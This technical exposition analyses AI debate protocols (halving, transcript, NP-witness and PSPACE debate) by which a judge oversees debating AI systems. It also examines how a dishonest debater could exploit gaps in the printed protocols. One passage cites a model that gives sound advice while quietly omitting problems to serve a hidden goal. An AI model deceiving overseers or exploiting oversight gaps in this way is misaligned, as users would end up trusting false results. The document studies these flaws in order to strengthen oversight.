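Theorem 5.1 does not let the judge choose which messages to read, because that choice is part of cross-examination. If the judge could choose, it could use B's 20 bits to find the disputed step and then read only the two ends of the last stretch, which would mean reading about 20,000 symbols instead of 200,000.

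TrueBit shortens the messages by having the Solver post a *hash* of each configuration, a short fingerprint computed from the whole configuration, instead of the configuration itself. The hashes have a tree structure (a *Merkle tree*), so the Solver can later prove what is on any one square by revealing about log S more hashes. For the final check, the judges see only the machine's state, the head's location and the squares next to it. The example would need roughly 24,000 bits by Teutsch and Reitwießner's formula, with two configurations posted per round and 256-bit hashes. A memory ten times larger would add only about 3,400 bits, while the halving protocol's 200,000 symbols would grow to two million.

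Hashing weakens the guarantee because two different configurations can have the same hash, and a Solver who found a suitable pair could switch one for the other without detection. Finding such a pair is infeasible for real computers if the hash function is good, so *Refereed delegation of computation* guarantees security only against opponents with limited computing power. The A′ of Definition 4.1 has no such limit and could search until it found a pair. Teutsch and Reitwießner note that posting complete machine states would remove the risk but use more resources. The halving protocol posts complete states.

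## The protocol that challenges one line of a full transcript

In the halving protocol, the judge reads full snapshots of M's memory, so the judge's work grows with the memory. The second deterministic protocol instead uses the transcript, which records what M writes at every step. A writes the whole transcript in one message, B names one wrong entry, and the judge checks that entry. The judge's work depends on the length of a single question, regardless of how much memory M uses.

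### Definition 5.2 and Theorem 5.3

A run of a million steps has a transcript with a million entries, so the judge can save time only by leaving most of them unread. The halving protocol does not allow this, because there the judge reads every message. In Definition 5.2, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore set out a stronger form of debate, *debate with cross-examination*, which adds two powers:

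- The judge may look up chosen parts of the debate without reading the rest.
- A, B and the judge may question independent copies of both debaters, and the copies cannot communicate.

A protocol with cross-examination must meet the same completeness and soundness conditions as before, in debates that allow both powers.

Suppose an oracle machine M decides a language L in T steps, and each of its queries has length l. Then, by Theorem 5.3, a protocol with cross-examination deterministically decides L. The honest debater needs O(T log T) time, and the judge needs O(l log T) time and O(1) oracle queries (in fact at most one, as in the halving protocol). The only change from Theorem 5.1 is that l replaces S in the judge's time. This can only help, because M has to hold a query in its memory to ask it, so l is at most about S.

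Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020. The idea is that a debater will find it harder to lie if several separate copies of it have to give consistent answers. With language models, developers can create these copies by running the same model several times, or by querying it again with the earlier messages removed.

The proof of Theorem 5.3 relies only on the judge's ability to look things up and never uses the copies. The protocol for random human judgements does use them, because A and B have to toss coins together. Each asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number, and the sum is random as long as one of them is honest. Even there the copies are optional, since the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean takes its random numbers from outside the debate.

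Later papers use the word more loosely. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" to mean the challenge itself, in which one debater writes out a computation and the other points to an error. Holland and colleagues call B the "cross-examiner".

Reading only part of the transcript saves computing time but no human time. A judge that read all million entries would still ask a person only one question, and a computer can read a million short entries in a fraction of a second.

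### The three moves

The rules below fill some gaps in the printed version, described later in this section. Each transcript entry records the symbol that M writes at that step and the internal state it enters. The last entry also records M's output. For every step t, the judge can find the relevant coordinates I(t), which are the earlier entries M reads to produce entry t.

1. A sends a transcript a₁, a₂, …, a_T. An honest A sends the true one.
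2. B names a number t between 1 and T. An honest B names an entry that does not follow from the entries it depends on.
3. The judge looks at the last entry and outputs 0 if it does not give the output 1. Otherwise the judge reads entry t and the entries in I(t), and works out what M would write at step t. If that step is an oracle query, the judge asks a person for the answer. The judge outputs 1 if the result matches entry t and 0 if it does not.

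If the judge looks up an entry that is missing or unreadable, A loses. If B names a number outside the range, B loses.

A commits to all T entries at once, before learning which one B will challenge, so the protocol needs no recursion. The halving protocol, by contrast, needs log T rounds because A reveals a little about the run in each round and B narrows the dispute in response.

The protocol works only if A cannot change the transcript after writing it. Suppose A′ instead kept the transcript private and revealed entries on request, and the contract had eight clauses, of which only the sixth was bad. If B challenged entry 6, A′ could reveal a count of 5 both before and after clause 6, which is correct because clause 6 is bad. If B challenged entry 8, A′ could reveal counts of 7 before clause 8 and 8 after it, which is a correct step because clause 8 is sound. A′ could answer any single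 challenge this way, though no error-free transcript contains all of these answers.

Chen and colleagues faced this problem in their work on checking a single AI system without a rival. Their judge also inspects a few items in a long list of questions and answers, but has to ask the system for those items and cannot be sure that the list was fixed beforehand. In one of their protocols, the system first sends a checksum, a short value computed from the list, and later has to prove that the list it is using has the same checksum. They also use hash trees, as TrueBit does. The transcript protocol needs neither checksums nor hash trees, because A hands over the full list at the start, and a million entries of a few bits each fit in less than a megabyte.

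### The eight-clause contract again

The contract has one bad clause, number 6, so the true final count is 7 and M rejects. A′ needs a transcript that ends in 8. The simplest one counts every clause as sound:

| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Count that A′ writes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Is it true? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
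| Does it follow from the entry before? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Each entry depends on the previous entry and on one clause of the contract. B names entry 6. The judge sees that the last entry is 8, as required for an accepted contract, and then reads entries 5 and 6. A person says that clause 6 is not sound, so the count should have stayed at 5. A′ wrote 6, so the judge outputs 0.

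B would lose by naming entry 7 or 8, although both are false, because they only carry the earlier mistake forward. Entry 8 gives a count of 8, but the true count is 7. The judge checks it only against entry 7, which gives 7, and clause 8, which is sound, so the step from 7 to 8 is correct and the judge outputs 1. B has to find a *local error*, an entry that does not follow from the entries it depends on.

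A true entry can also be a local error. Suppose A′ writes 1, 2, 4, 4 for the first four clauses. The fourth entry is true, but it does not follow from the third, because clause 4 is sound and should have raised the count from 4 to 5. B could win by naming entry 3 or entry 4.

B could win on this contract without a transcript, because a single bad clause is enough for rejection. B could name clause 6, and the judge could ask about it. The transcript becomes necessary when one answer does not settle the result. If M accepted any contract with at least seven sound clauses, a contract with two bad clauses should fail, but showing the judge one bad clause would not prove that. With a transcript, A′ has to claim a count of at least 7 when the true count is 6. At some step the transcript must therefore raise the count when it should not, and the judge can expose that step with one question.

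### Proof that the correct side wins

Let y₁, y₂, …, y_T be the true transcript of M on input x. There is only one, because the oracle is deterministic.

**Completeness.** Suppose M(x) = 1. An honest A sends y, whose last entry gives the output 1. For any step t that B′ names, the judge computes step t from true entries, gets the same y_t that A sent, and outputs 1.

**Soundness.** Suppose M(x) = 0. If the transcript that A′ sends does not end with the output 1, the judge outputs 0 at once. If it does, it differs from y in at least the last entry. Let t be the first place where the two differ. M produces entry t from entries that come earlier, and all of those are true. Applying M's rule to them therefore gives y_t, which is not what A′ wrote. B names t, the judge repeats this calculation, and the judge outputs 0. ∎

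As in the halving protocol, unlimited computing power does not help A′, because every transcript that ends in the wrong output has a first false entry.

To find the line to challenge, B runs M and compares each step with A's message, stopping at the first difference. B again simulates only the real run, and the question the judge asks the person comes up in that run.

The printed proof contains only the claims that some entry must be incorrect given its relevant entries and that B can find it by running M. Such an entry exists because there is a first difference, and B can find one quickly by locating that difference.

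### What the printed protocol leaves out

Neither the 2023 version of the protocol nor the 2024 conference version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires the judge to check that the last entry is 1. Without this check, A′ can win every debate by sending the correct transcript. For the example contract, A′ would send the true counts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7. Every entry follows from the one before, so B has no incorrect entry to name, and the judge outputs 1 for a contract that M rejects. The proof assumes that a dishonest A′ has to send an incorrect transcript, which is true only if the transcript must end in 1. The same paper's protocol for random judgements does include the check, because the judge outputs the last entry if B raises no objection.

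The paper also defines a transcript entry as just the bit that M writes at that step, which may not be enough to check the next entry. For example, a contract checker might write no count and instead track in its internal state whether it has met a bad clause. It writes 0 after each of the first seven clauses and its verdict after the eighth. The true transcript for the example contract is eight zeros, while A′ writes seven zeros and a 1, so only the last entry is false. The judge cannot tell this from the earlier entries, because they would be zeros whether or not the clauses were sound, and would have to ask people about the clauses again.

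Recording M's internal state in each entry solves this problem. A′ must then write "no bad clause so far" after clause 6, and one question shows this is false. A Turing machine has a fixed number of internal states, so each entry grows by only a constant number of bits.

The most serious gap in the printed protocol is that B not only names t but also tells the judge which entries are in I(t), so a lying B′ can name the wrong ones. Suppose all eight clauses are sound and an honest A writes the counts 1 to 8. B′ objects to entry 5 and claims that it depends on entry 3. The judge reads a count of 3 there, learns from a person that clause 5 is sound, and expects a count of 4. A wrote 5, so the judge rules against A, who made no mistake. The judge therefore needs some other way to find I(t).

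In a smaller slip, the paper's notation lets B name any number from 0 to T, though there is no entry 0. The rule that B loses by naming a number outside the range covers this case.

### How the judge can find the relevant entries

For the contract checker, I(t) is easy to find, since M uses the previous count and clause t at step t, whatever the contract says. In general, the judge cannot know where M's head is at step t without running M, because the head's movements depend on what M has read. For example, a different contract checker might jump to an appendix when a clause mentions one.

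One solution is to rewrite M so that its head always follows the same route. Pippenger and Fischer (1979), in *Relations Among Complexity Measures*, call a machine *oblivious* if its head positions depend only on the time, not on the input. They proved that a two-tape oblivious machine can simulate T steps of any machine with one-dimensional tapes in O(T log T) steps.

Impagliazzo and Moeller (2011) explain how this works in *Simulations of Turing Machines*. The simplest method is to mark the head's position on the tape and sweep the whole tape at every step to find the mark, which takes O(T²) steps. The faster method uses the fact that the head cannot get far in a short time. Before simulating a stretch of the run, the machine moves the squares near the head to the front of its tape. It then simulates each half of the stretch in the same way and moves the squares back. Moving them takes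 time proportional to the length of the stretch. The stretches at each level of recursion add up to the whole run, and there are log T levels, so the total is O(T log T). For T = 2²⁰, ignoring constant factors, this is about 21 million steps instead of 1.1 trillion.

Once the route is fixed, the judge needs very few entries. According to the lecture notes, each step depends only on the machine's previous state and on what the machine last wrote on the square it is now reading. The previous entry gives the state. The route gives the time of the last visit to that square, and the entry for that time shows what the machine left there. If the head has never been there, the square still holds its original contents, which may be part of x. With two tapes, the judge looks up one last visit for each tape.

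This fits within the debaters' time bound. The simulation takes O(T log T) steps, which accounts for the log factor in the theorem's bound. A can write down each entry as the simulation produces it, so tracking the head does not add another log factor.

However, Pippenger and Fischer's result is about ordinary machines and does not cover oracle queries. For an oracle machine, the times of the queries and the squares that hold the questions would have to be fixed too. The contract checker meets this condition because it always queries the oracle about clause t at step t, but a research plan in which each question is chosen along the way does not.

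A different repair leaves M unchanged and has A also record, in each entry, where M's head was and where it moved. After B names t, A lists the squares that M reads at step t and says when M last wrote on each. B may then reply with a later visit to one of those squares, and the judge can check the reply by reading one more entry. If t is the first false entry, all earlier entries are true, so B can expose any false time that A′ gives. If A is honest, B′ cannot produce a later visit because there isn't one. An oracle query has l bits, so A lists at most about l timestamps of log T bits each. This stays within the O(l log T) bound and needs one extra message from each debater.

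### The version for circuits

The problem of finding I(t) disappears if the computation is a circuit, a network of simple gates with fixed connections. Each gate takes one or more bits and outputs one bit. Everyone knows the wiring, and so knows which values each gate depends on.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to bound the number of bits a judge has to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a function f, DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits of the input and the debate that a judge must inspect to always reach the right verdict. Their Theorem 6 says that if a circuit with s gates computes f, then

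DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

Alice, who argues that f(x) = 0, writes down the value of every gate. Bob, who argues that f(x) = 1, may name one gate. These roles are the reverse of those in 2023. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. If the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, Bob wins.

This version includes the check on the output. If Bob names the output gate and Alice has written 1 as its value, he wins, because she is arguing that the output is 0. The judge looks at the output gate only when Bob names it, so the check doesn't require reading any extra bits. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 23 bits.

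The theorem covers circuits without an oracle. Chen and colleagues represent tasks that need human judgement as circuits with oracle gates, whose outputs are the oracle's answers. If an oracle gate were challenged, the judge would read l input bits instead of two and ask a person one question. The first-error argument still works because the gates can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones.

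Any Turing machine can be turned into a circuit, but the method matters much more to A than to the judge. Impagliazzo and Moeller's lecture notes describe a direct method that checks every square of the tape at every step and needs O(T²) gates. Pippenger and Fischer's method needs only O(T log T). For T = 2²⁰, again without constant factors:

| Method | Gate values A has to write | Bits the judge reads |
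|---|---|---|
| Every square at every step | About 1.1 trillion | 43 |
| Fixed head movements | About 21 million | 28 |

The judge reads only 15 more bits with the wasteful method, because doubling the circuit's size adds just one bit to the gate's number, but A has to do about 50,000 times as much work.

### Two ways to count the judge's work

The judge in the transcript protocol makes one oracle query, but also has to read the number that B names, which is about log₂ T bits long. Reading it counts towards V_time, not towards the human effort.

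No protocol can avoid most of this reading. Suppose f depends on all n bits of its input, so that changing any one of them can change the answer. Then the judge must read each input bit in at least one possible debate. If the judge reads one bit at a time and chooses each place to look from the bits already read, there are at most two options for the second place, four for the third, and so on. A judge who reads k bits in total therefore has fewer than 2ᵏ possible places to look. These must include all n input bits, so k must be greater than log₂ n.

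For an input of a million bits, Theorem 6 gives an upper bound of 43 bits of reading if the circuit has n² gates, and 63 if it has n³. Both are tiny compared with the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same input size as an example and say that reading around 20 bits is enough however hard the problem is. That is too optimistic, because 20 is roughly the minimum and the upper bound depends on the circuit.

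For a machine with oracle queries, most of the judge's reading is to assemble the question. Take T = 2²⁰ and a question of l = 1,000 bits. The line number B gives takes 20 bits. If M wrote the parts of the question at scattered times, the judge needs 1,000 entries with 20-bit addresses, which take 20,000 bits in total. This is where the bound O(l log T) comes from. If M wrote the question in consecutive steps, one address is enough, and the judge reads only roughly l + log T bits. If the disputed step is not an oracle query, the judge reads only a few entries.

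The bound contains no term for the input length n, so the judge must be able to look up parts of x without reading all of it. In the contract example, the judge opens the contract at clause 6. The bound also relies on the judge being able to reach any entry directly by its number. On an ordinary Turing machine tape, the head would have to pass over every entry on the way.

Both honest debaters run M at most once, in O(T log T) time as before. A always has to complete the run, but B can stop at the first false entry, which in the contract example comes after six of the eight steps.

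### Choosing between the two protocols

The two protocols differ in what the debaters write and what the judge has to read.

| | Halving protocol | Transcript protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's time | O(S log T) | O(l log T) |
| Length of A's messages | log T configurations of S symbols each | T entries |
| Rounds | log T | 1 |
| Recursion | Yes | No |
| Preferable when | M runs for a long time with little memory | M uses a lot of memory, or each round is slow |

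With T = 2²⁰ and S = 10,000, A sends 200,000 symbols in the halving protocol and about a million entries in the transcript protocol. A sends less in the transcript protocol once S exceeds T/log T, which is about 52,000 symbols here. The judge reads only a small part of the transcript, so its length matters mainly to the debaters and whoever stores it.

The comparison of the judges' times is slightly unfair to the halving protocol, because only the transcript protocol lets the judge read selectively. If the halving judge could do the same, it would read only about 20,000 symbols in this example, close to the figure for a scattered question of 1,000 bits. The difference grows with M's memory, because a configuration always includes all of it and a question need not.

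Listing every gate value can also save the judge a lot of reading compared with a step-by-step search. *Debate is efficient with your time* includes a second protocol for circuits, in which Alice does not list the values. The debaters start at the output gate and take turns naming one of the current gate's inputs until they reach a bit of x, which the judge can look up. The judge reads one bit per level to follow their path, and then the input bit. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates and 1,024 levels, the judge reads 1,025 bits, compared with 23 when Alice lists all the values and Bob points directly to the error. For a circuit with very few levels, the search can require slightly less reading.

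The transcript protocol is also closer to how language models work, since a model that reasons in writing produces a transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues relate their protocols to *process-based feedback*, in which people supervise the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In their caffeine example, A carries out the review and quotes text from each study to justify including it. If B objects to one decision, a person judges that decision without repeating the review.

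In ordinary language, though, no tape shows which earlier passages a decision depends on, so the plan has to specify them. If the plan requires reviewers to judge each study from its own text, the judge knows what to show the person. If the plan doesn't specify the passages, B′ can claim that a decision depended on some other passage, as in the example with the wrong count.

The halving protocol is better suited to very long computations. A run of 2⁶⁰ steps has a transcript of about a billion billion entries, too many to store, while the halving protocol needs only 60 configurations. To know what is in those configurations, an honest debater would still have to run M for almost all of the 2⁶⁰ steps.

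## Problems where the debater must first propose a solution

The halving and transcript protocols check a procedure that somebody has already chosen. Often the user has only a goal, such as a contract that suits two companies, and the model has to propose a solution. Theorem 7.1 extends the transcript protocol to this case. The judge still needs at most one human answer, but the theorem does not cover the work of finding the proposal.

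### Solutions that a person could check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe these problems with the class NPᴼ, or NP with an oracle. By their Definition 3.1, a language L is in NPᴼ if there is a polynomial-time oracle machine M such that

x is in L if and only if M(x, w) = 1 for some string w of length polynomial in n.

The string w is a *witness*, or proposed solution. M only has to check w, not find it, and it may make polynomially many queries to the oracle. If some polynomial-time oracle machine can decide L from x alone, L is also in the class Pᴼ. Every language in Pᴼ is in NPᴼ, because M can ignore w.

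For example, let x be a list of what two companies want from a deal. M takes a draft contract w and queries a reviewer about whether each clause is sound and whether the contract meets each wish on the list. x is in L if an acceptable contract exists. A single acceptable contract proves that x is in L, but proving that x is not in L requires showing that every possible contract fails.

### The caffeine question, with and without a plan

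Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two versions of their review of caffeine studies. In the first version, a researcher supplies the plan:

1. Search for studies of caffeine consumption and learning in college students.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
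3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Use meta-regression to look for the sources of those differences.

Here the plan is M and the existing literature is x, so the transcript protocol applies directly.

In the second version, the researcher only asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and tells the model to produce a plan, justify each step and then carry out the plan. The plan and its justification are now the witness w. M is a short set of instructions to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then execute the plan. These instructions would suit almost any research question. B can attack the plan as well as its execution, for instance by objecting that nothing justifies the six-week minimum. If the plan has 20 steps and the search finds 200 studies, running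 M might take 220 questions, but the judge still asks at most one.

M must also output yes or no. Suppose it outputs 1, for yes, when the plan passes the check and the results show an improvement. By the definition of NPᴼ, the answer is then yes if *some* acceptable plan shows an improvement. A reviewer might accept both a six-week and a four-week minimum, even though only the four-week plan shows an improvement. A can then propose the four-week plan and win. B cannot win by pointing to the six-week plan, because its existence is not an error in A's plan. The researcher probably wanted to know what the evidence shows overall, and M would need stricter instructions to decide that.

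### Theorem 7.1 and its proof

Let L be in NPᴼ, and let M be a checker for L that takes T steps and asks questions of length l. By Theorem 7.1, a protocol with cross-examination deterministically decides L "given a witness w". The judge needs O(l log T) time and O(1) oracle queries. The protocol has two stages:

1. A sends a witness w.
2. A and B run the transcript protocol for M on the input (x, w).

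The judge must again check that the last entry of the transcript is 1. Otherwise A′ could win by sending a blank page as its contract and giving a correct transcript of M rejecting it.

**Completeness.** Suppose x is in L. An honest A sends a w with M(x, w) = 1. The rest of the debate is about M on the fixed input (x, w), which M accepts, so A wins by Theorem 5.3.

**Soundness.** Suppose x is not in L. Then M(x, w) = 0 for every w. Whatever A′ sends, B is on the correct side in the second stage and wins by Theorem 5.3. ∎

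A very long witness w does not help A′. M takes T steps, so it can read at most T symbols of w, and B can ignore the rest. The judge reads only the parts of w that the disputed step uses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the honest debater's time as O(T) in this theorem. In the proof, however, they state that the costs are the same as in Theorem 5.3, where the honest debater needs O(T log T). The proof supports the larger bound, so the theorem should be read as O(T log T). Both bounds are polynomial, so the error changes nothing else.

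A model can also be trained on problems in NP without debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares NP to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a single model proposes a solution and a human judges it by checking the whole thing. With a second debater, B, the human has to answer only one question, but the range of problems stays the same.

### The uncounted search

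The words "given a witness w" mean that the honest A receives w as an extra input. A's time limit covers writing out the check of w but not finding w, so the limit is the same whether A drafted a contract in a second or needed a century of computing.

This is a weaker kind of efficiency than the one in the earlier theorems. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017), a survey of proofs with a single prover, distinguishes several meanings of an efficient prover. In one, the prover may receive an auxiliary input, such as a witness. This suits cryptography, where the party making a claim has usually produced the proof along with it. In another, the prover receives only the claim, and finding a proof counts as part of its work. Doubly efficient interactive proofs, from which doubly efficient debate takes its name, use this stricter meaning, as do Theorems 5.1 and 5.3.

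Theorem 7.1 could not meet the stricter standard for every problem in NPᴼ unless NPᴼ = Pᴼ. Goldreich's argument for a single prover carries over to debate. Suppose that A, B and V all run in polynomial time without help and the protocol decides L. Then we can decide L by simulating the protocol with the honest A and B and returning V's verdict, which is correct on every input. The simulation takes polynomial time, so L is in Pᴼ.

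For some oracles the two classes provably differ. *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) constructs an oracle for which one query is enough to check a witness, but no polynomial-time machine can always tell whether a witness exists. The problem is to decide whether the oracle accepts any string of length n. There are 2ⁿ such strings, and a polynomial-time machine can query only a tiny fraction of them. If the oracle accepts only one 100-bit string, chosen at random, a debater who tries a million strings has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of finding it.

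Even if P equalled NP for ordinary problems, the resulting fast algorithm would not help here, as Aaronson explains in *Doing my oracle duty* (2010). It would need a formula describing which strings the oracle approves, but a black box only answers individual queries.

Human judgement is probably more helpful than this. A reviewer who rejects a contract can usually say which clause is wrong, and a nearly acceptable contract often needs only a small fix. Models have also been trained on many contracts that people approved. Search may therefore be quick for much ordinary work, but the time it takes depends on the task and the model, and Theorem 7.1 does not bound it.

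### When A finds no solution

Suppose an acceptable contract exists but A cannot find one. M rejects every contract A sends, so any transcript that ends in 1 contains an error that B can expose. The judge then outputs 0, even though A's side was correct that an acceptable contract exists. This doesn't contradict completeness, which applies only when A has a valid witness.

A verdict of 0 therefore means that A's proposal failed, and better proposals may exist. A verdict of 1 is stronger because, if B played honestly, the user already has a solution.

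B does not have this problem. As in the transcript protocol, it only has to find an error in A's check of the contract that A sent, and the count of B's work leaves out no search. B does not need a witness or have to prove that every possible contract is bad.

Even for a fixed language, the choice of M can determine whether A has to search. Suppose that in the factor-naming scheme A instead claims that a number is composite. If M checks whether w is a factor, A has to find one, but if M runs a fast primality test, A needs no witness and can use Theorem 5.3 directly.

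Even when A finds solutions, the theorem does not constrain which one it offers. A can choose a w that exploits human mistakes, and it can also choose harmfully among solutions that people judge correctly. *Unexploitable search* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, gives the example of a model that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice is sound, but the model systematically leaves out problems that the researchers have overlooked.

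The proposed remedy is another game, in which Bob secretly picks a test that labels some outputs as bad and Alice then picks an output. Alice wins if the test does not flag her output. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar output that scores equally well and passes. The aim is to make Alice vary her choices so that she cannot keep favouring one hidden goal. The first target is only that at least half of her outputs be good. Even this assumes that every bad output has a good one nearby that scores about as well. It is also not known whether the game works for players with limited computing power.

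### Claims that a plan is the best

Users often want the best plan, not only one that passes. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. If a better destination exists, Bob names it, and a judge who can compare any two destinations rules for him. With perfect play, Alice can win only by naming the best destination. Formally, there is a choice w such that a comparison M(x, w, w′) outputs 1 for every alternative w′. Theorem 7.1 covers only the "there is a w" part.

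The protocol can let B send one alternative w′ after A sends w. The transcript protocol then runs on the comparison of w and w′, and the judge again asks a person at most one question. Having M try every alternative would take too long, because the number of possible plans can grow exponentially.

If w really is the best plan, A wins against every w′. If it is not, B has to find a better one, and nobody counts the cost of that search. This didn't matter in the 2018 analysis, where debaters had unlimited computing power. With limited debaters, moving the search from A to B also changes the kind of mistake the judge makes:

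| A's claim | Who has to search | Verdict if the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| M accepts x | Nobody | No search to fail |
| Some plan passes M's check | A | Rejects a true claim |
| This plan is the best | B | Accepts a false claim |

The last mistake is more worrying because the user ends up trusting something false. If A and B are copies of one model, B can probably find any better plan that A knows about, so A gains little by holding one back. A plan that neither copy can find will not come up in the debate, so in practice a win for A means that its plan is the best these models could find.

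It would be safer if A could attach a proof that no better plan exists, but for some oracles there is no such proof of manageable length. Baker and colleagues show this for the claim that the oracle approves no string of length n. Suppose a checker accepts a proof of that claim after asking about a million strings. They change the oracle so that it approves one string of length n that the checker never asked about. The checker receives the same answers and still accepts the proof, but the claim is now false. They repeat this for every possible checker in turn to build an oracle for which no checker works. The same problem arises for a proof that people would prefer no other plan, unless something links their judgements of the plans the proof mentions to their judgements of all the others.

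Some problems do have that kind of structure. Goldreich gives the example of finding the maximum flow through a network, such as the most freight a railway can carry from one city to another. To show that a schedule carrying 500 tonnes a day is optimal, A can name a set of lines that can together carry at most 500 tonnes a day and whose closure would disconnect the cities. All freight between the cities has to cross one of those lines, so no schedule can carry more. A can send the schedule and the list of lines together as w, and Theorem 7.1 applies without B having to search.

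The railway also gives a yes-or-no question for which either answer has a short proof. If the railway can carry 600 tonnes a day, a schedule proves it, and if it cannot, a set of lines with a lower total capacity does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concentrate on such problems in their 2025 work on prover-estimator debate. The problems form the class NTIMEᴼ(T) ∩ coNTIMEᴼ(T), in which a machine with access to the oracle can check a proof of either answer in T steps. In prover-estimator debate, A can choose its side but still has to find the proof. The question "is this plan the best?" generally falls outside the class because a yes may have no short proof, although a better plan proves a no.

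## How debate for PSPACE differs

Debate can settle much harder questions than whether an acceptable contract exists if the debaters have unlimited computing power, as Irving and colleagues assumed in 2018. Their judge, which stands in for a human, can be any polynomial-time algorithm. Such debates decide exactly the problems in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

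According to the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, doubly efficient debate changes the 2018 model in two ways. It treats human judgement as an oracle, and it requires the honest debater's strategy to be computationally efficient. The second change makes the class of problems that debate can solve much smaller.

### Debates as formulas with alternating choices

Suppose A makes the only move in a debate. A sends x, and the judge's algorithm H computes a verdict of 1 or 0 from the question q and the move x. A can win exactly when

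∃x: H(q, x) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is". This is NP. If B may reply with y, A needs a move that survives every reply, so A can win exactly when

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

where ∀ means "for all". The debate about vacation destinations has this form. Each further move adds another ∃ or ∀. Any fixed number of moves gives one level of what theorists call the *polynomial hierarchy*, and a number of moves that grows polynomially with the length of the question gives PSPACE.

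Here is a small formula in which every variable is one bit:

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂: (x₁ = 1 or y₁ = 1) and x₂ ≠ y₁.

A picks x₁, B picks y₁, A picks x₂, and the judge checks the condition. A has to start with x₁ = 1, because if A picked x₁ = 0, B could make the first part false by picking y₁ = 0. A then wins by setting x₂ to the opposite of whatever B picks for y₁, so the formula is true.

The same reasoning works for any such formula. Whenever the rest of the formula is true, some value of the next variable keeps it true if A is to move, and every value does if B′ is to move. If the formula starts out true, an honest A can therefore keep it true until all the variables have values, and the judge then computes 1. If it starts out false, an honest B can keep it false in the same way.

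### Why these debates decide exactly PSPACE

To show that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, we have to turn a computation with polynomial memory into such a formula. Let M be a machine with S symbols of memory. M has at most exponentially many configurations, and if it ever repeated one it would run forever, so if M halts, it does so within a number of steps T that is at most exponential in S. Write Reach(C, D, t) for the claim that M gets from configuration C to configuration D in t steps. Then

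Reach(C, D, t) holds exactly when ∃E ∀b: Reach(C_b, D_b, t/2),

where b is a single bit, b = 0 stands for the half from C to E, and b = 1 stands for the half from E to D.

This is the halving protocol written as a formula. A chooses the middle configuration E, and B chooses which half to dispute. Since T is at most exponential in S, a polynomial number of halvings leaves one step for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues take their formula from a textbook theorem, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch the halving proof in *Debate is efficient with your time*.

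The bit b keeps the formula short. Because B uses it to pick one half, each level adds only one configuration and one bit. If we instead wrote "the first half is correct and the second half is correct", each claim would contain two smaller claims, and after 100 halvings the formula would have 2¹⁰⁰ parts.

Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins any such debate. It follows one line of play to the end, runs the judge's algorithm, then backs up and tries the next move, reusing the same memory. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, pointed out in 2020 that this search needs only about as much memory as the debate's transcript takes up. The transcript has polynomial length, so these debates cannot decide anything outside PSPACE. ∎

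Irving and colleagues use the heading "DEBATE = PSPACE" but prove only the first direction. The full result is much older, and Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits it to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, describe it as a well-known fact about two-player games of polynomial length with no hidden information. The result also holds if the debaters and the judge can all query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is.

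### What perfect play costs

Suppose a formula has 100 variables and the players have set 60 of them. The other 40 have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations of values, about 1.1 trillion. A must work out which value of the next variable keeps the formula true. The direct way is to go through the combinations, and each extra variable doubles that work, though a good search can skip many combinations. At the start of the debate, when all 100 variables are unset, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

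No protocol could let the honest debater run in polynomial time on every problem in PSPACE unless PSPACE equals P, which hardly any complexity theorist believes. This follows from Goldreich's argument about simulating all the parties.

A commenter on the 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* used this to object to a family of safety proposals. The commenter argued that if physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, they cannot play the perfect strategies described in the proofs, so the proofs do not show that the systems people train will be safe. Another commenter replied that results about perfect play are still informative, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if it provably finds the best policy given unlimited data and computing power.

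That reply doesn't settle which side benefits when both debaters play imperfectly, since a liar might lose less from its mistakes than the honest debater does. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies, and do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. The objection doesn't apply to the honest debater in the 2023 theorems, because its winning strategy takes polynomial time.

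### The halving protocol on an exponentially long run

Theorem 5.1 does not require T to be polynomial. A machine with 100 symbols of memory can run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, for example by counting in binary, and the halving protocol can settle a dispute about that run too. The table compares this run with one of about a million steps.

| | Polynomial run | Exponential run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, T | 2²⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ |
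| Memory, S | 10,000 symbols | 100 symbols |
| Rounds | 20 | 100 |
| Symbols the judge reads | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Steps the honest debater simulates | About 1 million | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

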